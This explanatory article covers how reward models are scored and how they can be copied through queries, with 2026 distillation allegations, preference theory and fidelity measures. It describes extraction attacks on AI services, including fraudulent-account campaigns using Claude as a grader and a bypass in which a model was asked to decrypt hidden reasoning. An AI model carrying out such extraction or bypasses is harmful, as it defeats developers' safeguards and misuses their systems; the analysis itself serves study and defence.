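# How faithfully a reward model can be copied through queries, and what an approximate copy loses

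## Reward models and how they are copied through queries

A reward model is trained to take a prompt and an answer and return one number, which is higher for answers that people are predicted to like better. Developers build reward models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a language model by trial and error requires scoring far more answers than any team of raters could read. Developers collect a limited set of human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and then use its scores in place of the raters' judgements to train the language model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and companies have used many variants of it to make chatbots helpful, polite and unwilling to assist with certain requests.

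The judgements are expensive, so an outsider may prefer not to pay for them. Anyone who can query a reward model, or a language model trained on one, can use the replies to train a substitute. The substitute will agree with the original on only some answers. How closely it can match the original depends a good deal on what the replies contain, which depends on how a reward model produces its scores.

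### From comparisons to a score

Raters find it hard to give consistent marks out of ten, and one may give a seven to an answer that another gives a five. Developers therefore usually give them the easier task of choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt.

Turning such verdicts into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

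$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. As A's lead grows, the probability climbs towards 100% without reaching it. Only the lead matters: adding five to both rewards changes nothing.

The reward model itself is normally a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a number where it used to output a next word. Each training example holds a prompt, the answer the rater preferred ($y_w$, for "winner") and the answer the rater rejected ($y_l$). Training adjusts the model's weights to make this loss as small as possible:

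$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over all the comparisons. The loss is small when the model assigns high probability to the raters' verdicts.

Suppose the prompt is a request for an explanation of mortgages that a teenager could follow, and the reward model gives answer A a reward of 2.0 and answer B a reward of 1.2. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a rater picks A. If the rater picks A, the loss is $-\ln 0.69$, or about 0.37. If the rater picks B, the loss is about 1.17, and the gradient used to update the weights is more than twice as large.

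Now suppose ten raters compare the same two answers and seven choose A. The average loss is lowest when A leads by $\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85, which corresponds to a predicted 70% chance that a rater chooses A. A lead of 3 would also put A first, but the predicted chance would be 95%, and the average loss would rise from 0.61 to 0.95. The size of the lead therefore reflects how contested the choice was, and someone who learns only which answer won does not get that information.

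### What the score is for

Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the policy, the language model that will actually talk to people. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Left at that, the procedure tends to go wrong. The reward model has seen comparisons between a limited range of answers, its scores for text unlike those answers are guesses, and a policy under pressure to score well will drift towards whatever odd text the guesses happen to favour. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the language model as it stood before reward training began:

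$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the answers the policy produces, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an answer that the policy produces twenty times as often as the reference model receives a penalty of $0.1 \times \ln 20$, or about 0.3 units of reward.

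This objective has an exact solution, which matters a great deal for copying:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. If the reference model was equally likely to give either mortgage answer and $\beta$ is 0.5, the best policy gives A about five times as often as B, because $e^{0.8/0.5}$ is about 5. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the reward still affects how often the policy gives each answer, so an outsider can learn something about the reward model from the policy's outputs alone.

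### Model extraction

Computer scientists call the building of a copy through queries model extraction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define it by what the attacker has and wants. The attacker has black-box access, which means the ability to submit inputs and read outputs without seeing the weights, and perhaps a limited budget of queries. The attacker wants a surrogate model that reproduces the target's pattern of inputs and outputs. The work goes in three steps: design the queries, record the replies, and train the surrogate $M'$ on the resulting pairs so that it departs as little as possible from the target $M$,

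$$M' = \arg\min_{M'} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

where $N$ is the number of queries and $\ell$ is some measure of disagreement.

For a reward model, each $x_i$ is a prompt with one or two answers. If the target returns numbers, $\ell$ can be the squared difference between the two models' scores. If it returns only the preferred answer, the copyist can use the same Bradley-Terry loss, with the target's choices replacing those of human raters. Because the copyist is fitting the target's outputs rather than human judgements, the copy's fidelity to the target, including its mistakes, is distinct from its accuracy about human preferences.

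Zhao and colleagues distinguish attacks on a model's general abilities from attacks that use crafted prompts to extract one narrow behaviour. Copying a reward model is the narrow kind, since the behaviour being copied is judging. Zhao and colleagues also describe attempts to recover the weights themselves, but consider complete recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters. A copied reward model is thus a different network that behaves similarly, at least on inputs resembling the queries.

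Industry mostly uses another word, distillation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, defines it as a process in which a second model learns to replicate the original model's knowledge and capabilities by training on its outputs. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over using the same technique on another developer's model without permission. LawAI, in a legal commentary, objects to calling unauthorised distillation of a closed model "theft", because the distiller never breaks into the developer's systems to take the weights or source code, and the model remains a black box.

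### What a querier gets to see

How much each query reveals about a reward model depends greatly on the form of the reply. The forms below are ordered roughly from most to least informative.

- Numerical scores. The querier submits a prompt and an answer and receives $r(x,y)$ itself. Two queries about the mortgage answers return 2.0 and 1.2, which settles both the order and the lead.
- Answer probabilities. The querier faces the policy and learns how likely it is to give each answer. By the formula above, such probabilities blend the reward with the habits of the reference model, so the querier needs the reference model as well to separate the two, and the value of $\beta$ to get the scale right.
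- Pairwise verdicts. The reply is "A" or "B", one bit at most. If the original always names the higher scorer, leads of 0.8 and 3 produce identical replies. If its verdicts vary at random in line with Bradley-Terry, repetition helps: a hundred identical queries would return A about 69 times, and the lead follows from that.
- Rubric grades. The querier writes a list of criteria and has a general-purpose language model mark an answer against it, say from one to ten. A single grade of this kind can hold more information than a single verdict. It ranks lower because the criteria come from the querier, so the marks depend on the wording of the rubric as well as on whatever preferences the model took from its training.
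- Plain text. The policy simply answers. The querier sees one sample of what the reward encouraged, with no score attached and no losing answer to set beside it.

The kinds of access at the top of this list are mostly unavailable. Some developers publish reward models for anyone to download, so nobody needs to extract those. But the reward model behind a commercial chatbot is used during training, and customers get access only to the resulting policy. Someone who wants to copy that reward model usually has to do so indirectly, by inferring it from rubric grades or plain text, perhaps with some probabilities if the service provides them.

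### The allegations of 2026

Companies have nevertheless accused each other of doing something close to this on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Most of the exchanges were meant to harvest skills such as coding and the use of software tools. DeepSeek's share was the smallest, at a little over 150,000 exchanges (about 1%), but it is the one relevant to reward models. According to Anthropic, it included rubric-based grading tasks that "made Claude function as a reward model for reinforcement learning".

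A laboratory can use such grades in two ways. It can put Claude directly into the training loop, where Claude grades each answer the laboratory's policy writes and the grade serves as the reward. This takes a new query for every answer. Or it can collect a set of grades once and train its own reward model on them, which can then score any number of answers without another query. Only the second method produces a copy. Anthropic's description fits the first more naturally, though the same replies would serve for either. Anthropic did not say how many of the 150,000 exchanges were grading. If a tenth were, that would be 15,000 graded answers.

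Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the number of accused laboratories to seven and the number of exchanges about tenfold. The table compares its counts with those from February. The two sets of counts cover different periods, and in September Anthropic gave no count for SenseTime or MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges alleged | Period in 2026 | Alleged use of Claude as a judge |
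|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | before 23 February | rubric grading |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | before 23 February | none mentioned |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | before 23 February | none mentioned |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days, March and April | judging the quality of certain answers |
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | none mentioned |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | none mentioned |
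| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days, June and July | judging outputs, scoring and filtering training data |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | none mentioned |

The largest campaigns instead targeted Claude's reasoning traces, the working that a model writes out before its final answer. In the Zhipu case, Anthropic says Zhipu collected answers to security puzzles from another American company's model and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic also says that a distilled model does not inherit Claude's safeguards, a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

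The US government sided with the companies the same month. In the joint advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, its signals-intelligence, cybersecurity and federal police agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the firms had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also listed the models each firm allegedly distilled, but the dates for DeepSeek are inconsistent. GPT-5 is among the models they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, yet OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and by the agencies' own account R1 came out early that year. An error in the dates or an unstated reference to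 later versions of R1 and V3 would explain this, but the inconsistency is a reason to be cautious about the advisory's details.

On 30 September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about an attempt in July to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the operation down. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it and write it out. OpenAI tied a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. The operators wanted the models' reasoning, not their judgements, so the case shows how hard outsiders will work to widen their access but tells us little about reward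 models.

Outsiders can check little of this. In February Anthropic outlined how it made its attributions (matching IP addresses, request metadata, payment patterns, corroboration from other companies) but published no logs. CyberScoop points out that OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". The public evidence for the method is stronger than the evidence for who used it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that independent researchers had extracted encrypted reasoning from models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in early July, and that OpenAI confirmed the attack paths they found in its systems. This shows that the attack was possible, but the claim about who carried it out rests on OpenAI's word. The newest accusation has the weakest support. IBTimes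 UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, from anonymous sources, that the two firms trained their latest models on outputs of OpenAI's flagship, and notes that nobody has published server logs or training data to back it.

The accusers also have something to gain, since they compete with the firms they name and Anthropic's February post is partly an argument for restricting chip exports to China. These motives don't make the counts wrong, but the counts come from only one party.

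Moonshot denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. The charge against Alibaba was public three months before the September report. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic told two US senators that operators affiliated with Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges. Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by 25 June. The main critic they quote, Tian Feng, called distillation a widely used compression technique and the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian once headed a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic added to its own list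 three months later. Part of his argument has support in America. According to Caixin Global (2026), Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July, co-signed by Meta and Microsoft among others, urging policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorised data collection.

Countermeasures affect how good a copy can be. IBTimes UK reports an early estimate from Anthropic that new safeguards cut the data distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, which would leave a copyist with far fewer replies to learn from. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. A copyist would then train on some wrong answers and might not know which ones.

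## Why human preferences are a complex thing to copy

A reward model's score is based on judgements from many people, who cared about several qualities at once and weighted them differently. Much of that detail disappears when a developer fits the score, before any outsider queries the model.

### What a preference structure contains

Here, a preference structure has four parts: the qualities that count in an answer (such as accuracy, kindness, brevity and safety), how much of one quality people will give up for another, how that trade-off changes with the situation, and the pattern of who disagrees with whom. A list of qualities alone is not enough to predict a choice. Two raters may both value honesty and tact and still pick opposite answers because one tolerates more bluntness.

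Psychologists have measured such a trade-off in a small setting, and Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-Offs in Language Models*, reuse their experiment. Participants imagined that somebody had baked a cake, say, and wanted an opinion on it. They knew what the speaker really thought of the cake and chose what the speaker would say, with instructions to be informative, to be kind, or to be both. The model of their choices gives each possible remark $u$ a total value:

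$$U_{\text{total}}(u) = \omega_{\text{inf}}\,U_{\text{inf}}(u) + \omega_{\text{soc}}\,U_{\text{soc}}(u) + \omega_{\text{pre}}\,U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

The first term measures how well the listener can work out the speaker's true opinion, the second how good the remark will make the listener feel, and the third how the speaker comes across. The $\omega$ weights set the trade-offs between these terms, and they changed with the instructions people were given. The weight on the third term was 0.62 for people who were trying to be informative and 0.44 for people who were trying to be kind. People with both goals tended to serve both by describing a one-star cake as "not amazing", which is true and spares the listener's feelings somewhat.

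A reward model that receives the question and the remark but not the speaker's goal must use one set of weights for all three situations.

### Two gaps

Information about human preferences can be lost at two stages before it reaches a copied reward model. The first is when the developer collects raters' judgements and fits the original model to them, and the second is when an outsider fits a copy to the original's replies. Queries can at best eliminate the second loss, because the replies contain information about people only to the extent that the original captured it. If the original gives high scores to confident wrong answers, further queries will only make the copy reproduce this error more exactly.

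*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an original reward model departs from human preferences on the same comparisons it was trained on. These were the 160,800 pairs of replies in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful or the less harmful reply in each pair. The open-source project OpenAssistant had published two small reward models, each with 435 million parameters. One was trained only on other datasets and the other on those datasets plus HH-RLHF, so the team could compare scores from before and after training on HH-RLHF.

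The earlier reward model scored the rater's preferred reply higher in 57% of pairs, and the later one did so in 74%. In the other 26%, the later model scored the rejected reply higher even after training on the rater's verdict, which Revel and colleagues call alignment resistance. (Their abstract applies the 26% to pairs where a language model also disagreed with the raters, but their definition and counts cover the whole dataset.) In 8% of pairs, the earlier model agreed with the rater and the later one did not, so training removed some agreement, though it added much more.

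The reward model may not be at fault every time it disagrees with a human rater. The team had GPT-4 Turbo mark every text for helpfulness and harmlessness, the two intended features, and for 17 possible distractions, such as eloquence and positive sentiment. In 73% of pairs, the marks for helpfulness and harmlessness favored neither reply. In the rest, they agreed with the rater on 86% of the pairs that both reward models had got right, but on only 34% of those that both had got wrong. Some of the human verdicts may be mistakes. GPT-4 Turbo and the reward models may also share an interpretation of "helpful" that the raters don't, and the study doesn't really show which explanation is right.

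The same marks allow a rough estimate of which qualities the score tracks. With other features equal, a harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than a harmful one before training on HH-RLHF and 2.09 points higher afterwards, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. A faithful copy would have to reward eloquence too, even though raters had no instruction to do so.

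A perfect copy of this reward model would agree with the raters on 74% of the pairs. A copy that matched the model on 90% of the pairs could agree with the raters on anywhere from 64% to 84%, depending on whether it differed from the model where the model was correct or where it was mistaken. If the differences were random, the copy would agree with the raters on about 69%. The model's replies do not show which of its verdicts are correct, so someone working from the replies alone cannot aim for the top of that range.

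### Disagreement that a single score hides

Part of the gap between people's preferences and the original reward model would remain even if every rater were careful and the developer had unlimited data. The model does not receive the raters' income, mood or reading of the instructions, all of which can affect their judgments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context".

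Suppose that answer A, relative to answer B, is worth +1 to 60% of raters and −3 to the other 40%, and that each rater picks whichever answer is worth more to them. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so Bradley-Terry training gives it a lead of

$$\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$$

But the average value of A relative to B is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-3) = -0.6$$

The reward model puts A first, although A leaves the raters worse off on average.

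Other populations would produce the same comparisons. If A were worth +3 to the 60% and −1 to the 40%, it would still win six times in ten and lead by 0.405, though its average value would now be +1.4. There might also be no factions, only raters who are each close to indifferent and choose A 60% of the time. Someone who queries the reward model sees 0.405 in each case, so repeating the query can't reveal which population produced it.

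This result depends on raters always choosing the option they prefer. If each of them instead chose with Bradley-Terry probabilities, A would win about 73% of the time in the larger group and 5% in the smaller one, or 46% overall, and its lead would be −0.17. The lead then has the right sign because raters choose more consistently when they care more, so their choices partly reflect the strength of their preferences. But it is still far from −0.6, and it doesn't show that there are two groups.

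Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for some populations, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to determine which answers have the higher average value. They also show that if the hidden context shifts the value of every answer by independent random amounts from the same distribution, then under mild conditions the learned order matches the order of average values. This assumption might describe ordinary carelessness fairly well, but it does not describe two groups who want different things.

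Their example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Feedback from this majority teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them slightly and hurts the poorer students a great deal.

When comparisons are spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their Borda counts. The Borda count is a voting rule, and here it is an answer's average chance of beating the others. Training produces this ranking because, at the minimum of the loss, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all opponents, equals its average win rate in the data. An answer with a higher average win rate therefore gets a higher score.

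The score for one answer therefore depends on which other answers the raters saw. For example, if three of five raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, then A beats B by three votes to two. But A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model scores B above A. Without C in the data, it would score A above B. An outsider who queries the finished model can't see which answers the developer showed the raters, so they can't correct for this effect.

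HH-RLHF has its own hidden context. Raters looked for the more helpful reply in about half its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion they used. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply, and counted how often the harmful reply scored above a safe one. They also tried a reward model that outputs a distribution of possible values for each answer instead of a single number.

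| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | both halves | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | both halves | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by its low end | both halves | 13.4% | 66.2% |

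The model trained on both halves is a compromise that matches neither set of raters' preferences. A model that predicts a distribution of values for each answer keeps more of the disagreement. In a version that fits a mean and a variance, differences between the answers account for 89% and 77% of the variation in value on the separate halves but only 53% on the combined data, a sign that something outside the text affected the raters' verdicts. Someone who copied such a model through queries would learn that people disagreed about an answer, though not who they were, while an ordinary reward model reveals neither.

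### Preferences that go round in circles

Majorities can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. It takes only three raters, each perfectly consistent:

- the first ranks the answers A, B, C
- the second ranks them B, C, A
- the third ranks them C, A, B

Each of the three majorities is two to one. A score that matched them would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. Every answer wins two thirds of its comparisons against one rival and one third against the other, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. Bradley-Terry training therefore gives them the same reward, just as it would for three equally good answers. A copy could match the original perfectly here without recording that people had strong and conflicting views.

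Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, leaving ties aside, a reward model can reproduce the majority preferences among a set of answers if and only if the set contains no such cycle. In their model, each rater draws a complete ranking of the answers at random, and some rankings may be more likely than others. With three or more raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

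That result is easy to overinterpret. It assumes that every ranking has some chance of occurring, including rankings that put gibberish above a good explanation, but real raters agree much more than that. A single cycle among hundreds of mediocre answers would also be enough for the theorem to hold, without doing much harm to a reward model. We would need data from raters to know how often people's preferences cycle among the few best answers to a real prompt.

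*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a preference model that can represent cycles. The model gives each answer a list of numbers, which in the simplest case is an arrow on a flat surface. The preference between two answers depends on the lengths of their arrows and the angle from one to the other. If three arrows of equal length point 120 degrees apart, each answer beats the next one around the circle. Arrows about 0.9 long give the two-to-one majorities above. Bradley-Terry is a special case in which one coordinate of each arrow is the reward and the other is a constant.

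To test it, they built four datasets of cycles from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-written ratings. They changed the criterion from pair to pair, so that honesty decided one comparison, truthfulness another and helpfulness a third. Their model predicted 100% of the verdicts, against 50% to 63% for Bradley-Terry. A strict ranking can get at most two of the three verdicts right in a three-way cycle, so the better Bradley-Terry results were near the ceiling of 67%. The team constructed these cycles, so the experiment shows that the model can learn cycles, but not how often people produce them.

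On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the gain was 7.4 percentage points with a small base model (Gemma-2B-it) and 1.3 with a larger one (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). RewardBench asks which of two answers to a prompt is better, and a lone pair can't form a cycle, so the extra numbers must be helping in some other way. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show that the arrow scheme has a weakness too: with a fixed number of dimensions, some cycles leave no room for an answer that beats every member of the cycle. Their remedy is to add an ordinary reward to the cyclic part,

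$$s(A,B) = \big(r(A) - r(B)\big) + c(A,B)$$

where $c$ can go round in circles and $r$ cannot. Their headline improvement on the newer RewardBench 2 is 1.23% with Gemma-2B-it. On this evidence a single score does most of the work on standard tests, though such tests would mostly miss the cases where it fails.

### What the base model adds

A reward model also contains preferences that no rater expressed, because it is built from a language model (the base model) that has already learned associations from an enormous amount of text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a possible answer to 54 questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

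Reward models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", higher. In earlier work, the group compared two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data. The top answers to that question were variants of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and variants of "Love" for the Gemma-based one. The word probabilities of the underlying language models show the same difference before any preference training.

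The team then trained its own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early on, stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. Across runs of different sizes, the two came close together only with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both even after 100,000. One-word answers are unusual input for a reward model, and the controlled runs used small models, so the exact threshold may not carry over to large ones. The underlying difference appears in Llama and Gemma language models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and if anything it grows with size.

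Murthy and colleagues found something similar in policies. They trained eight policies, one for each combination of two base models, two feedback datasets and two training methods, and used the cake model to track how each weighed information against kindness. The largest shifts came in the first quarter of training. The base model seemed to have a more lasting effect than the feedback data or training method, though with only two of each, this is suggestive at best.

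Base models contribute to both the gap between the raters and the original reward model and the gap between the original and its copy. The original departs from its raters in the direction of its own base model. The copy usually starts from a different base model, because the developers of closed chatbots don't publish theirs. Suppose that in every pair the copyist queried, the warmer answer was also the more accurate one, by the same margin. A copy that rewards only warmth would reproduce the original's replies as well as a copy that rewards only accuracy, and the associations in the copy's base model would help determine which one training produces. The two copies would score a warm but wrong answer differently.

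More and better-chosen queries reduce this freedom. Results from Christian and colleagues suggest that the number needed may be large compared with some real campaigns, such as the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic alleged against DeepSeek in February. An unknown share of those exchanges involved grading. The comparison is loose because a numerical grade can carry more information than the preferences used in these experiments, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with a reward model's scores as the training signal.

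### The case that the original is simpler

There is a good argument that a copyist can ignore most of this complexity. The raters are a changing population with moods and factions, but the copyist only has to learn the single function that the developer trained on their judgments. That function has a finite number of parameters, and in an ordinary reward model it returns the same score for the same text every time. Because each answer gets one number, the resulting rankings can't form a cycle, as majority votes among factions can.

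Fifty answers to one prompt form 1,225 pairs. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, and those 50 scores determine which answer is preferred in every pair. Zhang and colleagues argue against Bradley-Terry but identify this efficiency as its main attraction. Describing a population whose preferences can cycle might take a separate entry for each of the 1,225 pairs, and another 1,225 for every group that disagrees. Careless raters also add noise that the developer of a reward model must average away. Someone copying the reward model avoids this problem because the model's mistakes are the same every time.

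In the study by Revel and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and the OpenAssistant reward model often agreed with each other and disagreed with the human verdict, although they came from different developers. A copy built on a capable base model might therefore share many of the original's disagreements with its raters before the first query.

A reward model can be finite and still be complex. The OpenAssistant reward model is tiny by current standards but has 435 million parameters, and its scores respond to details that nobody intended. When the team had another language model rewrite a sample of the replies, changing the tone but keeping the meaning, agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. A copy that has learned the broad trade-off between helpfulness and harm could easily miss sensitivities like that. Other language models already have something like the broad trade-off, so copying it probably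 takes few queries, and most of the queries go to copying the unintended sensitivities.

The argument also assumes that the original is an ordinary reward model, which gives each answer a single score. Anthropic says DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Zhipu were using Claude itself as a judge, and a chatbot's choices need not fit a single score per answer. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between every pair of 50 items on each of four tasks. They varied the wording and the order of presentation and repeated each question. In one set of moral dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit somebody, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

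Even when the wording and order were fixed, random variation around a single ranking could not explain the pattern of choices. A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better. The team estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B answered the moral dilemmas as though it were switching among nearly five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as though it had one. The estimate for human answers to the same dilemmas was about 2.6. The higher estimates are less reliable, because in tests on artificial data the method worked well up to four rankings and less well at five.

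Chawla and colleagues suggest that these rankings reflect the many value systems in the training text. Values can't fully explain them, because OLMo 3 7B also needed nearly five rankings to decide which of two American cities has more people, a question with a right answer. Whether the cause is plural values or patchy knowledge, someone who copies such a judge by fitting one score to its verdicts will get an average of the rankings. The copy will therefore lose detail from the original, much as the original reward model lost detail from people's preferences.

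## What counts as a faithful copy

Whether a copy is good enough depends on what it is for. A copy used to train a pleasant chatbot needs to pick good answers, whether or not the original would have picked the same ones. But if the purpose is to find out where the original goes wrong, the copy needs to have the same faults.

### Four standards

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three possible goals for extracting an image classifier. These goals carry over easily to reward models, and reinforcement learning theory adds a fourth.

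- Label accuracy is how often the copy agrees with human judgements. The original's verdicts don't enter into it.
- Fidelity is how often the copy agrees with the original, right or wrong, on some stated collection of inputs.
- Functional equivalence means that the copy gives the same output as the original on every possible input, including gibberish that nobody would submit.
- Low regret means that a policy trained on the copy earns almost as much reward, as the original scores it, as a policy trained on the original.

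The last of these has a simple formula. Write $r$ for the original, $\hat r$ for the copy, $\pi_r$ and $\pi_{\hat r}$ for the best policies under each, and $J_r(\pi)$ for the average score that the original gives to a policy's answers. Then

$$\text{regret} = J_r(\pi_r) - J_r(\pi_{\hat r})$$

Label accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the original makes mistakes. Suppose raters have compared 1,000 pairs of answers and the original agrees with them on 740, matching the 74% rate that Revel and colleagues found for the OpenAssistant reward model. Copy A disagrees with the original on 200 pairs, 150 that the original got wrong and 50 that it got right. Copy B disagrees with the original on only 50 pairs, distributed at random, so the original got about 37 of them right and 13 wrong.

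| Model | Pairs where it agrees with the raters | Pairs where it agrees with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 740 | 1,000 |
| Copy A | 840 | 800 |
| Copy B | 716 | 950 |

Copy A predicts the raters better than the original does, but it is a poor copy. Copy B is much more faithful to the original, though it predicts the raters worst of the three. A copyist could get something like copy A by starting from a stronger base model than the original's, or by training on public human comparisons as well as the original's replies. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes the aim of accuracy extraction as matching or surpassing the target without its errors. Surpassing the target is harder in practice. When Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 queries to copy a classifier of house numbers, the copy classified 97.07% of test pictures correctly, compared with 97.36%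 for the original.

A copy's measured fidelity depends on the inputs used to test it. The same team trained copies of a small classifier of clothing pictures on the original's own training images and its label for each, a combination no real copyist would have. The copies matched the original on about 93% of ordinary test pictures, 67% of pictures altered to fool the original, and 60% of pictures made of random noise. Even when a copy had the same random starting point and order of training examples as the original, agreement on ordinary pictures rose only to 93.7%. Clothing pictures are very different from chatbot answers, but the pattern should worry anyone who plans to train a policy on a copy, because training pushes the policy towards answers that were unusual among the copyist's queries.

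A functionally equivalent copy, which gives the same score as the original on every input, would remove that worry, but confirming equivalence may not be feasible. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two neural networks are equivalent is NP-hard in general (no known method does it efficiently in every case), even for someone who has both sets of weights. Functional equivalence is also stricter than training requires. A copy that adds five to every score differs from the original on every input, yet the same policy is best under both.

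### Agreement and rank correlation

Pairwise agreement is the easiest measure of fidelity to compute. It is the share of answer pairs, each pair responding to the same prompt, for which the copy and the original rank the same answer higher. Computing it requires only the original's rankings, not its scores, and it gives every pair equal weight.

That last property can hide a serious failure. Take 100 answers to one prompt, and suppose the copy ranks them exactly as the original does, except that it puts the 50th best answer first. The copy is wrong about that answer against each of the 49 better ones, and right about everything else. There are 4,950 pairs, so agreement is

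$$1 - \frac{49}{4950} \approx 99.0\%$$

But anyone who uses the copy to choose an answer gets the 50th best. If the original's scores run evenly from 100 down to 1, that answer scores 51, about halfway between the best answer and the worst.

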